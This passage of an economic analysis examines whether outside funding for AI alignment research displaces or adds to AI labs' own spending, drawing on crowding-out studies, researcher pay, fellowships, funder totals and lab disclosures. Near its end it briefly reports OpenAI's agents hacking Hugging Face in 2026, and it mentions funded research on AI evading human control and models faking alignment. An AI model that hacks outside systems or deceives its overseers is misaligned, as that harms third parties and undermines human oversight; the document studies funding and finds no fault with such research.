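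Research spending is the outcome that matters most for crowding out, but the evidence that university inventions affect it is weaker than for other outcomes. Companies' spending is estimated to fall when universities patent more, but if patents had no effect, an estimate this far from zero would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Among firms that publish scientific papers, which resemble labs more than other firms do, the estimated fall is smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimated rise in spending from more dissertations holds up in both groups. None of these estimates gives a crowd-out rate, because they measure the response to more patents or dissertations, not to more public dollars.

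Arora and colleagues suggest two reasons why university inventions might displace company research. A firm that can license an invention, or buy the start-up that owns it, has less need to invent something itself. Or the start-up may become a competitor and reduce what the firm can earn from its own inventions. Access to outside inventions should raise the firm's value, while competition should lower it. Firms with more exposure to university patents lost market value, so competition seems to have been the stronger effect.

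Papers and patents affect company research differently partly because patented research is closer to a working invention. When Arora and colleagues replaced university patents with a broader measure, papers later cited by a patent, they again found that companies patented and published less. Papers can therefore also displace company research if they are close enough to a working invention.

Over the whole period, university research displaced more of the average firm's research than it stimulated. Relevant university patents rose about thirtyfold between 1986 and 2015, while relevant dissertations rose by about two-thirds. Arora and colleagues estimate that the rise in university patents reduced the average firm's output by about 19 patents a year and that the rise in dissertations increased it by about 6, compared with an average of 28 a year. These figures are rough because they extrapolate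 from the effects of small changes to those of a much larger change.

That seems to conflict with the crowding in that Bergeaud and colleagues found in France. One possible reason is that the French programme led firms to commission work from universities, whereas American university inventions often ended up in start-ups that competed with established firms. The studies also measure different things, since the American calculation is about patents and publications and the French one is about spending.

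*Management Science* had accepted a revised version of the American study, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, by April 2026, according to Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2026). The revision keeps the main findings on people and inventions but narrows the conclusion about papers. The average firm still shows little direct, immediate response to papers, but they are more likely to complement a firm's own research in the life sciences and among firms near the technological frontier.

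### The same split in alignment research

Nobody has tested this split on alignment research, so the following is inferred from other industries. Abstract knowledge would correspond to papers in fields such as complexity theory or game theory. If labs behaved like the average firm, such papers would barely change their spending, and the crowd-out rate, *c*, would be close to 0. A funder might welcome that, but it could also mean that labs were ignoring the research. Arora and colleagues think that firms fail to respond to papers because they lack the capacity to use them.

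Training programmes would supply labs with alignment researchers, much as doctoral programmes supply companies with scientists. Labs might respond by hiring more people and doing more research, or they might just spend less on recruitment and training. The comparison is loose, because a doctorate takes years and a short course may add much less to what a lab can do.

Ready-to-use methods, such as a tested monitoring tool or a set of safety evaluations with working code, would be the counterpart of inventions and are the outside results most likely to replace a lab's own work. A single grant can produce all three kinds of result. A university team might release a tool that lets labs cancel a project this year, and train a student whom one of those labs hires three years later. The grant's apparent effect on lab spending would then depend on when researchers measured it.

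Patents are an imperfect comparison for alignment methods, and could overstate or understate how much outside research displaces a lab's own. Competition seems to have driven much of the displacement among US firms, and it would mostly be absent here because an alignment non-profit rarely competes with a lab for customers. But a firm has to pay for a university patent or for the start-up that owns it, while most alignment methods are free, which makes it cheaper for a lab to use an outside method in place of its own.

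Patents are also a poor measure of labs' alignment work, because labs publish some of it and keep some secret, and a patent count would miss most of both. Company publications and research spending are better measures, which is a reason to give the first row of the table less weight than the others.

A shift away from alignment can go unseen even in spending data, because these studies measure all of a company's research together. If a lab with a fixed budget moved money from alignment to capabilities, the measured crowd-out rate would be 0. Such shifts happen in other industries. David and colleagues describe a 1982 study by Link, in which federal money raised US manufacturers' total research relative to their size but led them to do less basic research and more product development.

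These studies also covered research that companies expected to profit from. A public discovery about a disease can prompt a drug company to spend more because it could lead to a new drug, but a discovery about how to prevent a catastrophe may not lead to any product. Crowding in of the kind found in France or in the pharmaceutical industry is therefore more plausible for alignment work that also makes models more useful or reliable.

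Companies' responses also vary by industry. Arora and colleagues warn against generalising from the life sciences, the source of both the NIH evidence and Toole's. In that industry, unlike most others, they found no fall in company publications when universities patented more. Computing and software firms, the nearest group to AI companies, cut their patents and publications about as much as firms elsewhere. But the data end in 2015, before today's AI labs took anything like their present form.

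Labs also differ from the average firm because they work at the technological frontier. Arora and colleagues counted a firm as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth for novel patents that year. At these firms, a 10% increase in university patents reduced their scientific publications by about 0.6%, compared with about 1.5% at other firms, and had almost no effect on their patents. The patent result may partly reflect the definition, since a firm with many novel patents necessarily has many patents. Frontier firms also responded more strongly to a larger supply of trained scientists. These results suggest less crowding out at labs than at the average company. The revised finding on papers suggests that labs may even build on outside theory that most firms would not use.

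But a lab at the frontier in training large models may not be at the frontier in every branch of alignment. It may employ dozens of interpretability researchers and nobody who works on complexity theory. Outside papers on interpretability could lead it to run more experiments, while its researchers might not read papers on complexity theory until someone turned them into a method the lab could use.

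## Hiring, pay and training of alignment researchers

Outside funding can affect a lab before the funded research produces any results, because the researchers it pays might otherwise have worked at the lab. If the number of people able to do alignment research this year is fixed, a new institute has to hire some of them away from other employers.

### More money for the same people

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that if people are the main input, research spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. When the number of researchers can't grow, extra spending can only raise their pay. This is true even of a subsidy that leads companies to spend more of their own money, so a programme can crowd in private spending and still produce no extra research.

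Suppose there are 1,000 qualified alignment researchers, 600 at labs and 400 elsewhere, all earning $400,000. If a funder pays outside groups to hire 100 more, all 100 have to come from labs, because nobody else is qualified. If labs employ one fewer researcher for every $1,000 increase in pay, pay has to rise to $500,000 for labs to employ 100 fewer.

Labs now spend $250 million on 500 researchers, compared with $240 million on 600 before, and outside groups spend $90 million more. The crowd-out rate in dollars is −10/90, or about −0.11, which looks like mild crowding in. Measured in researchers, the rate is 1, because labs have lost one researcher for each one that outside groups hired. If labs instead cut two jobs for every extra $1,000 in pay, the same 100 people would move, but pay would rise only to $450,000, the labs' wage bill would fall to $225 million, and *c* would be about 0.23.

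Higher pay may also attract newcomers. In the table, labs again cut one job for each $1,000 rise in pay, but the number of people entering the field varies.

| New researchers per extra $1,000 of pay | Pay | Researchers at labs | All researchers | Lab wage bill | Crowd-out rate in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | 500 | 1,000 | $250m | −0.11 |
| 1 | $450,000 | 550 | 1,050 | $247.5m | −0.12 |
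| 3 | $425,000 | 575 | 1,075 | $244.4m | −0.08 |

The crowd-out rate hardly changes from row to row, but the number of extra researchers ranges from 0 to 75. A funder who looked only at lab budgets would therefore learn almost nothing about how much research the money had added.

Moving alignment researchers from labs to outside groups can be worthwhile even if the total number stays the same. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, argued in *Reflections on AISI* that safety work inside AI companies tends to fall within a narrow range of strategies, and that independent groups might supply the strategies that work. Romer considered a similar defence of government research grants, that officials might direct scarce scientists to better projects than the market would. He noted that even strong supporters of the grants hesitated to claim this. Outside groups can also add to alignment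 research by hiring people who were working on capabilities.

### Goolsbee's study of scientists' pay

The best-known evidence that public research money raises pay is Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes to salaries, and Goolsbee argued that the supply of scientists responds little to pay. To see how much federal research spending ended up in pay, he compared it with the wages of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

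Wages rose significantly with federal spending, especially in occupations close to defence. Federal research spending grew by 11% relative to the size of the economy during the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, and Romer reports estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. An employer whose budget grew by 11% while pay rose by 6.2% could hire only about 4.5% more physicists.

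Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. At the upper end, a programme that seemed to have added 150 researchers would have added only 100. He also inferred that government money crowds out private invention, because it raises researchers' wages and companies with no federal funding have to pay the higher wages too. His example was a computer manufacturer that competes with defence projects for electrical engineers.

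A general boom in technical pay probably doesn't explain the result. According to Forbes ASAP, the gains went to aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not benefit. But a military build-up also brings more orders for aircraft and weapons, and some of the rise in pay may have come from companies hiring engineers for production rather than research. The crowding out is also inferred from higher wages, not measured directly from the private research that companies gave up. Romer called the data crude, but thought they showed the effect of a weak supply response on wages, at least in the short run.

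### How fast the supply of researchers grows

Romer wrote that scientists usually need four to eight years after a first degree to earn a doctorate, and found that American universities had adjusted slowly to demand. The number of engineering graduates was no higher in 1995 than in 1981. The number of doctorates awarded each year in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995, but about two-thirds of the increase came from students who were not US citizens. A country that admits people from abroad can therefore increase its supply of researchers faster than its own students' choices would suggest.

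Subsidies have raised researchers' pay elsewhere too. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of the wages of companies' research staff. Between 1997 and 2004, a 10% increase in the share of the wage that the scheme covered raised research pay by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. If many new researchers had entered the field, the long-run effect should have been smaller than the short-run effect. However, Lokshin and Mohnen modelled workers as sharing in their employer's subsidy, and workers can bargain for a share even when replacements are plentiful.

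Other evidence suggests that the supply of researchers does respond. The defence study by Moretti and colleagues found that public funding crowded in company research spending. Higher wages alone could have raised that spending, but the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, reports that companies also employed more research staff. That study covered whole industries in many countries, where firms can recruit from neighbouring fields and from abroad, whereas Goolsbee's largest effects were in narrow specialisms during a rapid build-up.

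There are few experienced alignment researchers, and funding for them has grown quickly. But machine-learning engineers can retrain for alignment work in months, so the supply of beginners should grow much faster than the supply of physicists did.

### What employers pay for alignment research

No study appears to have repeated Goolsbee's test for alignment, so the evidence here has to come from job adverts. The lab adverts, both from 2026, are OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The nonprofit adverts are Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, from September 2026, and FAR AI's *Research Scientist*, which is undated and may be older. The government advert is the AI Security Institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, from March 2026.

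| Employer | Kind | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lab | $250,000–445,000, plus equity |
| Anthropic | Lab | $315,000–340,000, plus equity |
| Resolution | Nonprofit | $236,000–930,000 |
| FAR AI | Nonprofit | $80,000–175,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Government | £65,000–145,000 |

Resolution's pay range covers five levels of seniority. A research scientist who can run a well-defined project would typically join on $236,000 or $346,000, and someone who can lead a larger area on $451,000. These salaries are close to what the labs offer in cash, but Resolution's advert includes no equity, which could be worth a great deal at a lab. UK AISI pays less than the labs, even though it pays well above the usual civil service scale. At one level in its *Research Scientist* advert, a "technical talent allowance" roughly doubles the base salary of £42,495.

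At least one outside employer now offers researchers roughly what labs pay, but it is unclear whether such offers have raised pay at the labs. Labs compete with one another for machine-learning staff, most of whom work on capabilities, and that much larger market may largely determine alignment researchers' pay too. If so, a new nonprofit would pay the going rate without changing it much, and a lab that lost someone could look for a replacement in the wider pool. The example of the 1,000 researchers would then overstate the effect on pay, except for the most senior people, whom a lab can't replace with a good engineer from another team.

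### Headcount and moves between employers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, a wider category than alignment, up from about 300 in 2022. It put 40 of them at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 50 at UK AISI. On these figures, the three labs employed about one in seven.

The lab numbers are probably too low. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output, and made an intuitive guess for each organisation. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author kept raising the figures for past years to include overlooked groups, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. The numbers also exclude staff who work on safety part of the time.

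The analysis also gives a growth rate of 21% a year, or about 125 people on a base of 600. That rate is probably too low because it is calculated as if each organisation had always been its current size, which inflates the early years. A doubling between 2022 and 2025 would be 26% a year, though part of that increase may be due to the 2025 list being more complete. At either rate, 100 extra outside posts would use up most of a year's growth.

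Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to pursue alignment theory and automated research, plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch in June under its original name, Sequent. Its founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, another alignment nonprofit. They acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that recruiting the same people as everyone else may worsen the shortage.

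Irving, one of the founders and a senior safety researcher, worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, then left DeepMind in December 2023 for UK AISI, a government body. In 2026 Irving moved to Resolution, also outside the labs, citing family reasons and a wish to return to the San Francisco area. No lab lost anyone in that move, but UK AISI lost its chief scientist and at least two other researchers from its alignment team. New outside money can take staff from older outside programmes, and a crowd-out rate that tracks only labs would miss this.

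Outside money may also keep people from joining a lab. Resolution's founders considered joining one but decided against it, partly because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm and partly because they thought labs had settled on too few approaches. Without funding for a new organisation, some of them might have joined a lab anyway, so the funding may have crowded out lab staff even though nobody left a lab.

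Senior researchers also matter because they supervise juniors. In late 2025, MATS, a fellowship programme that trains alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many said that there were too few senior researchers to do this, and that money did not solve the problem because each can mentor only so many people well. Employers therefore turned away promising candidates who needed guidance. An organisation that hires senior researchers and doesn't train beginners, as Resolution plans to do at first, reduces the supply of mentors elsewhere and could slow the field's growth for some years.

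The interviews also showed that labs separate research roles from implementation, which means building safety measures into products, and fill most implementation roles with engineers they already employ. This makes labs less exposed to competition from outside groups that hire alignment researchers, since they compete mainly for the research roles.

### Fellowships and where their alumni go

Training eases the shortage of researchers. In the example, suppose that after outsiders have hired their 100 researchers, a fellowship adds another 100 qualified people to the field. Pay falls back to $400,000, labs return to 600 researchers, and their wage bill drops from $250 million to $240 million. In a study of budgets, this $10 million cut would look like crowding out, even though labs had gained 100 alignment researchers.

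MATS is the largest such programme for technical work. It runs for 12 weeks and takes about 120 fellows at a time. For summer 2026, it offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing power, housing and meals. Stipends and computing alone would cost about $3.2 million for a cohort of that size. Philanthropies, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, pay for most of this. But many of the mentors work at labs, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the labs contribute their senior researchers' time, which is among the scarcest inputs, and get an early look at possible recruits.

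By the programme's own count, about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found a similar share among 647 people from nine fellowships, some of them in policy or journalism, with most of those still in the field working for nonprofits. If these findings are right, fewer than 40% of all alumni do safety work at labs, other companies, universities and governments combined. The author treats the results as a rough guide. They cover only people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and those who have left the field may be less likely to list it.

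A 2025 alumni survey by MATS seems to give a much higher figure for labs, between 50% and 100% of respondents in each cohort, but neither dataset gives a reliable share. The survey also places 83% to 100% of respondents in the same cohorts at AI safety organisations, so the two categories must overlap heavily, and the lab figure can't be a count of people employed by labs to do alignment. Answering was also voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to respond.

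Some MATS alumni add to the demand for researchers as well as the supply. According to MATS, about a tenth have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One of these was Timaeus, whose researchers later helped found Resolution. The fellowship therefore helped create a company that competes for staff with the labs it helped supply with researchers.

### More alignment work or a cheaper recruitment process

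A lab that hires a fellow may be expanding its alignment research or filling a post it would have filled anyway. The MATS interviews suggest that both happen. A trained recruit lets a team grow if its growth was limited by a shortage of people who can work independently. But some large, established organisations had capped their headcount and could not expand even when they could have supervised more people. A trained recruit at one of these organisations only takes a post that would have gone to another applicant.

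In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited the MATS fellowship with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a résumé line or a reference mainly helps employers identify people who were already able, which saves some of the cost of finding them. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 8% of alumni thought the programme had made no difference to their progress through job applications.

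Labs pay for some training themselves. Anthropic runs its own fellows programme, which accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or only about 30 people, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Though small, the programme weakens ARM Fund's argument that labs leave training newcomers to others. If philanthropies stopped funding fellowships, labs might expand their own. They would have plenty of applicants, since MATS turned away about 2,000 people for its summer 2026 cohort.

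The admissions process at MATS could help settle part of this. For the empirical research track of that cohort, staff ranked applicants by a composite score, and roughly the top 600 advanced to the next stage. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so comparing their careers a few years later would show whether advancing affected whether they ended up in alignment. Economists have used the cut-off for NIH grants in the same way.

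A lab that hires a fellow has not necessarily expanded, because it may have hired the fellow in place of another candidate. To tell whether labs expanded, researchers would need each lab's records of alignment posts opened and filled, pay offers, and spending on its own training, from before and after the fellowships grew. Labs don't publish these records. If fellowships draw labs into more alignment work, total lab headcount should rise soon after a large cohort graduates, compared with similar teams that recruit few fellows. If they mostly save labs money, headcount should stay the same while vacancies fill faster and in-house training shrinks.

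### AI systems as researchers

Fixed staff numbers limit research less when money can buy something that does the same work. Romer thought this objection was weak for equipment, which accounted for only 5% to 7% of spending on university research. Computing power is a much bigger part of the cost of alignment research. According to cleverhack's map, MATS provides each fellow in its winter 2027 cohort with $2,000 a week of computing power, more than the $1,250 stipend.

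AI agents can already write code and run experiments, and Resolution expects to spend heavily on them. Outside money spent on agents does not draw staff away from the labs. If one experienced researcher with a set of agents can do what used to take a team of five, the same number of people can produce far more research, and a grant can add more than the example of the 1,000 researchers suggests.

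Automation could still intensify the competition for senior staff. The people MATS interviewed found that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did, because they noticed badly designed generated code. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years and research judgement to become more valuable. Those forecasts date from late 2025, and AI has improved quickly since. If the forecasts are right, labs will have more reason to outbid nonprofits for people who can direct many AI agents, and programmes that mainly train junior researchers will do less to relieve the shortage.

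Resolution's founders are unsure that automation will work in time. They think current models lack the judgement to choose which theorems to prove or which experiments to run, and that some of the models' mistakes will be very hard to catch. They also expect labs to keep some of their strongest models from general release for long periods, and to refuse outside groups access unless those groups invest heavily in security. Outside researchers would then depend on labs for the best automated labour, however much money they had.

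## The record of outside and lab spending on alignment

Outside funders' published figures show that their funding for AI safety has grown very quickly, but labs publish too little about their alignment budgets for outsiders to tell whether those grew faster or slower over the same years.

### What outside funders have committed

Research money passes through several stages. A donor pledges it, a grantmaker commits it to a project, and the recipient spends it, often over several years. Most published totals are commitments, and they vary with what the funder counts. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has at least three totals for 2025:

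| Year | Technical AI safety | Technical safety, security and field-building | All AI safety, as others estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46m | $168m | – |
| 2025 | $157m | $351m | about $400m |
| 2026 | – | over $1bn expected | about $1bn expected |

The first column comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the second from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the third from the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Funding for technical AI safety, the closest of the three categories to alignment research, more than tripled in 2025, while funding for the wider category in the second column roughly doubled. The wider category includes training programmes and security work, and a lab might respond quite differently to funding for those.

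In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But later in the year, the funder was on track to nearly triple that giving and had committed $352 million in August alone.

An open call for technical proposals contributed to the jump in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Technical grants for the whole year, including any made outside the call, totaled almost four times the expected $40 million.

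The grant to Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, shows how much a commitment can differ from spending. At $160 million, it is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant and exceeds all its technical grants of 2025 combined. But only $108 million is unconditional, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. If Resolution spent the unconditional part evenly over three years, it would spend $36 million a year. A data series of commitments would instead record $160 million in 2026 and nothing afterwards. Researchers who matched such a series to labs' annual budgets would look for the labs' response in the wrong years.

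Other donors are growing too, by the estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

Many of these figures are the compiler's best guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview, for example, doubles the growth of the first half of the year. The bulletin's estimates, including those for Coefficient Giving and several smaller funders, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds.

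Some of this money appears in more than one organisation's total, so adding the totals together would count it more than once. For example, the nonprofit FAR.AI runs a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking* page. The $30 million in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also includes commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which all report their own totals.

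Government grants that are clearly for alignment or safety are smaller. The £27 million for the UK's Alignment Project comes only partly from British public money. UK AISI lists Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and a Canadian government institute among the backers. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

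Alignment spending within ordinary university research is harder to measure. In 2022 the UK's public research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, but "responsible and trustworthy" AI was only one of several priorities. The funding overview that counted only research on risks from advanced AI estimated universities' own contribution in 2023 at between $220,000 and $64 million, depending on how much loosely related work one includes.

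Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that all philanthropic giving to AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion. Both sources attribute the slow pace of giving to a shortage of people who can find and vet projects. If a lab cut its own alignment research because it expected this money, the gap could therefore last for years.

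### What labs disclose

No lab appears to publish an annual alignment budget. The public evidence consists of fragments such as Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week, outsiders' guesses at team sizes, and counts of published papers. These measure different inputs and outputs, so they cannot be combined into a record of spending over time.

The same 2023 overview of funding estimated the labs' own spending on safety. It guessed the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, multiplied by typical salaries, and doubled the result to cover other costs. This gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is now out of date because teams and pay have grown. The author thought it was too low even then, because labs probably spend much more on computing than nonprofits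 do.

Repeating the method today gives a range too wide to settle much. The headcount estimates for 2025 put 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. If each costs $1 million a year, the total is $85 million. If the labs have twice as many, and each costs $2 million once shares are included, the total is $340 million.

Spending on computing power could matter more than either figure. For every $10 billion a lab spends on research compute, 6% would be $600 million, more than the bulletin's total for all outside funders in 2025. But Anthropic's 6% covers safety in general. If only a quarter of that were alignment research, it would be $150 million, about the size of Coefficient Giving's technical grants that year. Lab spending on alignment could therefore be well below or well above outside spending, depending on the definition.

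Labs also have reasons to describe their safety spending differently to different audiences. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a US company publishes before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Investors may welcome that, but a regulator or a worried employee would want to hear the opposite.

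According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 is less than 1% of one lab's cash. Anthropic's planned spending on computing power exceeds its cash on hand. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lower of two published figures, while Mowshowitz put total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

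A company with that much cash is like the lab in the simplest model, which can pay for any project it considers worthwhile. So outside funding could still displace the company's alignment spending, despite its wealth.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would give a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team.

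The team never received the promised share. In May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into wider research, according to Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg. Another eight researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, had left by August, according to a later Fortune article (2024).

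How far OpenAI fell short depends partly on how one reads its promise. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said the company never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. A later investigation by *The New Yorker* found that the team received only 1–2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That could have matched the 5% reading only if OpenAI's total computing power had grown to at least 2.5 times its July 2023 level, on which the promise was based. Using the announced 20% in a data series on lab spending would have overstated the team's share ten to twenty times.

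Outside money probably didn't cause the shortfall. Coefficient Giving's technical grants totaled $46 million in 2024, and Leike's complaint was about products. The episode shows that a lab's alignment effort can shrink for internal reasons, and a study of crowding out would have to separate those reasons from any response to grants.

A study that looked only at annual totals could also mistake these events for crowding out. OpenAI disbanded its team in 2024, and outside technical funding more than tripled in 2025. Over the two years, lab effort fell and outside money rose, but the fall came first. Funders may have given more because they saw a lab retreating. The loss to the industry was smaller than the loss to OpenAI, since Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic.

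### Why joint growth is weak evidence of crowding in

Labs have probably increased their spending on alignment since 2024, if only because their pay and computing bills have grown so much. Outside funding has grown too, but crowding in is only one possible explanation for why both have grown.

Coefficient Giving, an outside funder, attributes its urgency largely to rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, and unprecedented revenue growth at AI companies. These developments could also raise labs' own safety spending, because the first two give labs more to worry about and the third gives them more to spend. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $47 billion in late May 2026, according to R&D World (2026). If the company had kept safety at a constant share of a budget that grew in proportion to revenue, its safety spending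 would have risen about fivefold without any response to outside grants.

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving concluded that more capable models had made empirical safety research more tractable, and that the field now lacked funding and people more than it lacked useful research directions. Labs, which had the newest models first, could have reached the same conclusion and expanded their safety research independently of outside funders.

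An incident can raise outside and lab spending at the same time. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks and announced new security measures, as Fortune reported on August 18. It also brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, for which Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million over two years. Annual totals would show both a lab and an outside funder spending more, though much of the lab's response would have followed from the hack itself. The investigation may have prompted OpenAI to spend more than it otherwise would have, which would be real crowding in, but we can't separate that extra spending from the rest using totals alone.

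Comparing the growth of labs' research across topics would be more informative. The 2025 call marked eight of its 21 areas as favourites, including tests of whether AI systems can evade human control and experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned. It discouraged three others, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. After 2025, labs' research should have grown faster in the favoured areas than in the rest if outside money draws labs in, and slower if it displaces their work.

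Nobody appears to have made this comparison, and it would not be conclusive. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. Labs may have been about to expand in the same areas, or may already have covered them so well that little was left to add. The comparison would at least remove the effect of rising revenue, which should increase a lab's spending on all its research topics together.

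### The loss of FTX's money

A sudden loss of outside money is another test of crowding out, which implies that labs would then spend more. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, closed. The fund had opened that February and had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave about $73 million in all of 2022. Many recipients of FTX money had to return donations made after August 11.

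FTX's bankruptcy had nothing to do with labs' research plans, so it resembles a natural experiment. But there is no reliable measure of lab spending before and after it. The 2023 estimate of lab spending is $32 million, with a range $35 million wide. If the crowd-out rate had been 0.5, the loss of FTX's $32 million would have led labs to add $16 million, an increase that could easily go undetected given that range.

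OpenAI announced its superalignment team eight months after FTX went bankrupt. It had released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy, and the commercial success and public alarm that followed explain the new safety team much better than an effort to make up for lost grants from FTX's fund, which had operated for nine months.

Other donors also filled part of the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $13 million to AI safety in its first funding round of 2023, compared with about $7 million in all of 2022. Total outside money therefore fell by less than FTX's share, so labs had a smaller drop to respond to. Some researchers who lost FTX grants may have taken jobs at labs, which would raise lab spending even if no lab had decided to replace the lost research. The episode is consistent with crowding out, crowding in or no effect.

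FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic earlier in 2022, so the same fortune funded both outside grants and one of the labs.

### When outside money comes from lab shares

Ties between safety donors and labs are older than FTX. Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* how Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's organisation, which was one of the first to study extinction risk from AI. Thiel then became DeepMind's first investor. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

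These ties matter less than they might seem to for the record up to 2025, because Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook and the software company Asana. From 2026, lab shares could become the main source of new philanthropic money. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company sold shares at $83 each. The table uses figures from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and values Anthropic's charitable commitments at $87.64 a share, the closing price on November 23.

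| Source | Approximate value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | Company has transferred the shares but set no timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledged shares | $21bn | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match for employees' pledges | $49bn | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Seven co-founders' pledges | $118bn | Not legally binding |

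These sums are for all causes. Anthropic's largest announced gifts so far are $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. If 1% of the money in the first three rows went to alignment research over ten years, that would still be about $144 million a year, close to the total of Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025.

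The total of the first three rows changes daily with Anthropic's share price. Each $1 change in the price moves the total by about $1.6 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. Even once the shares can be sold, many will go into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying money out.

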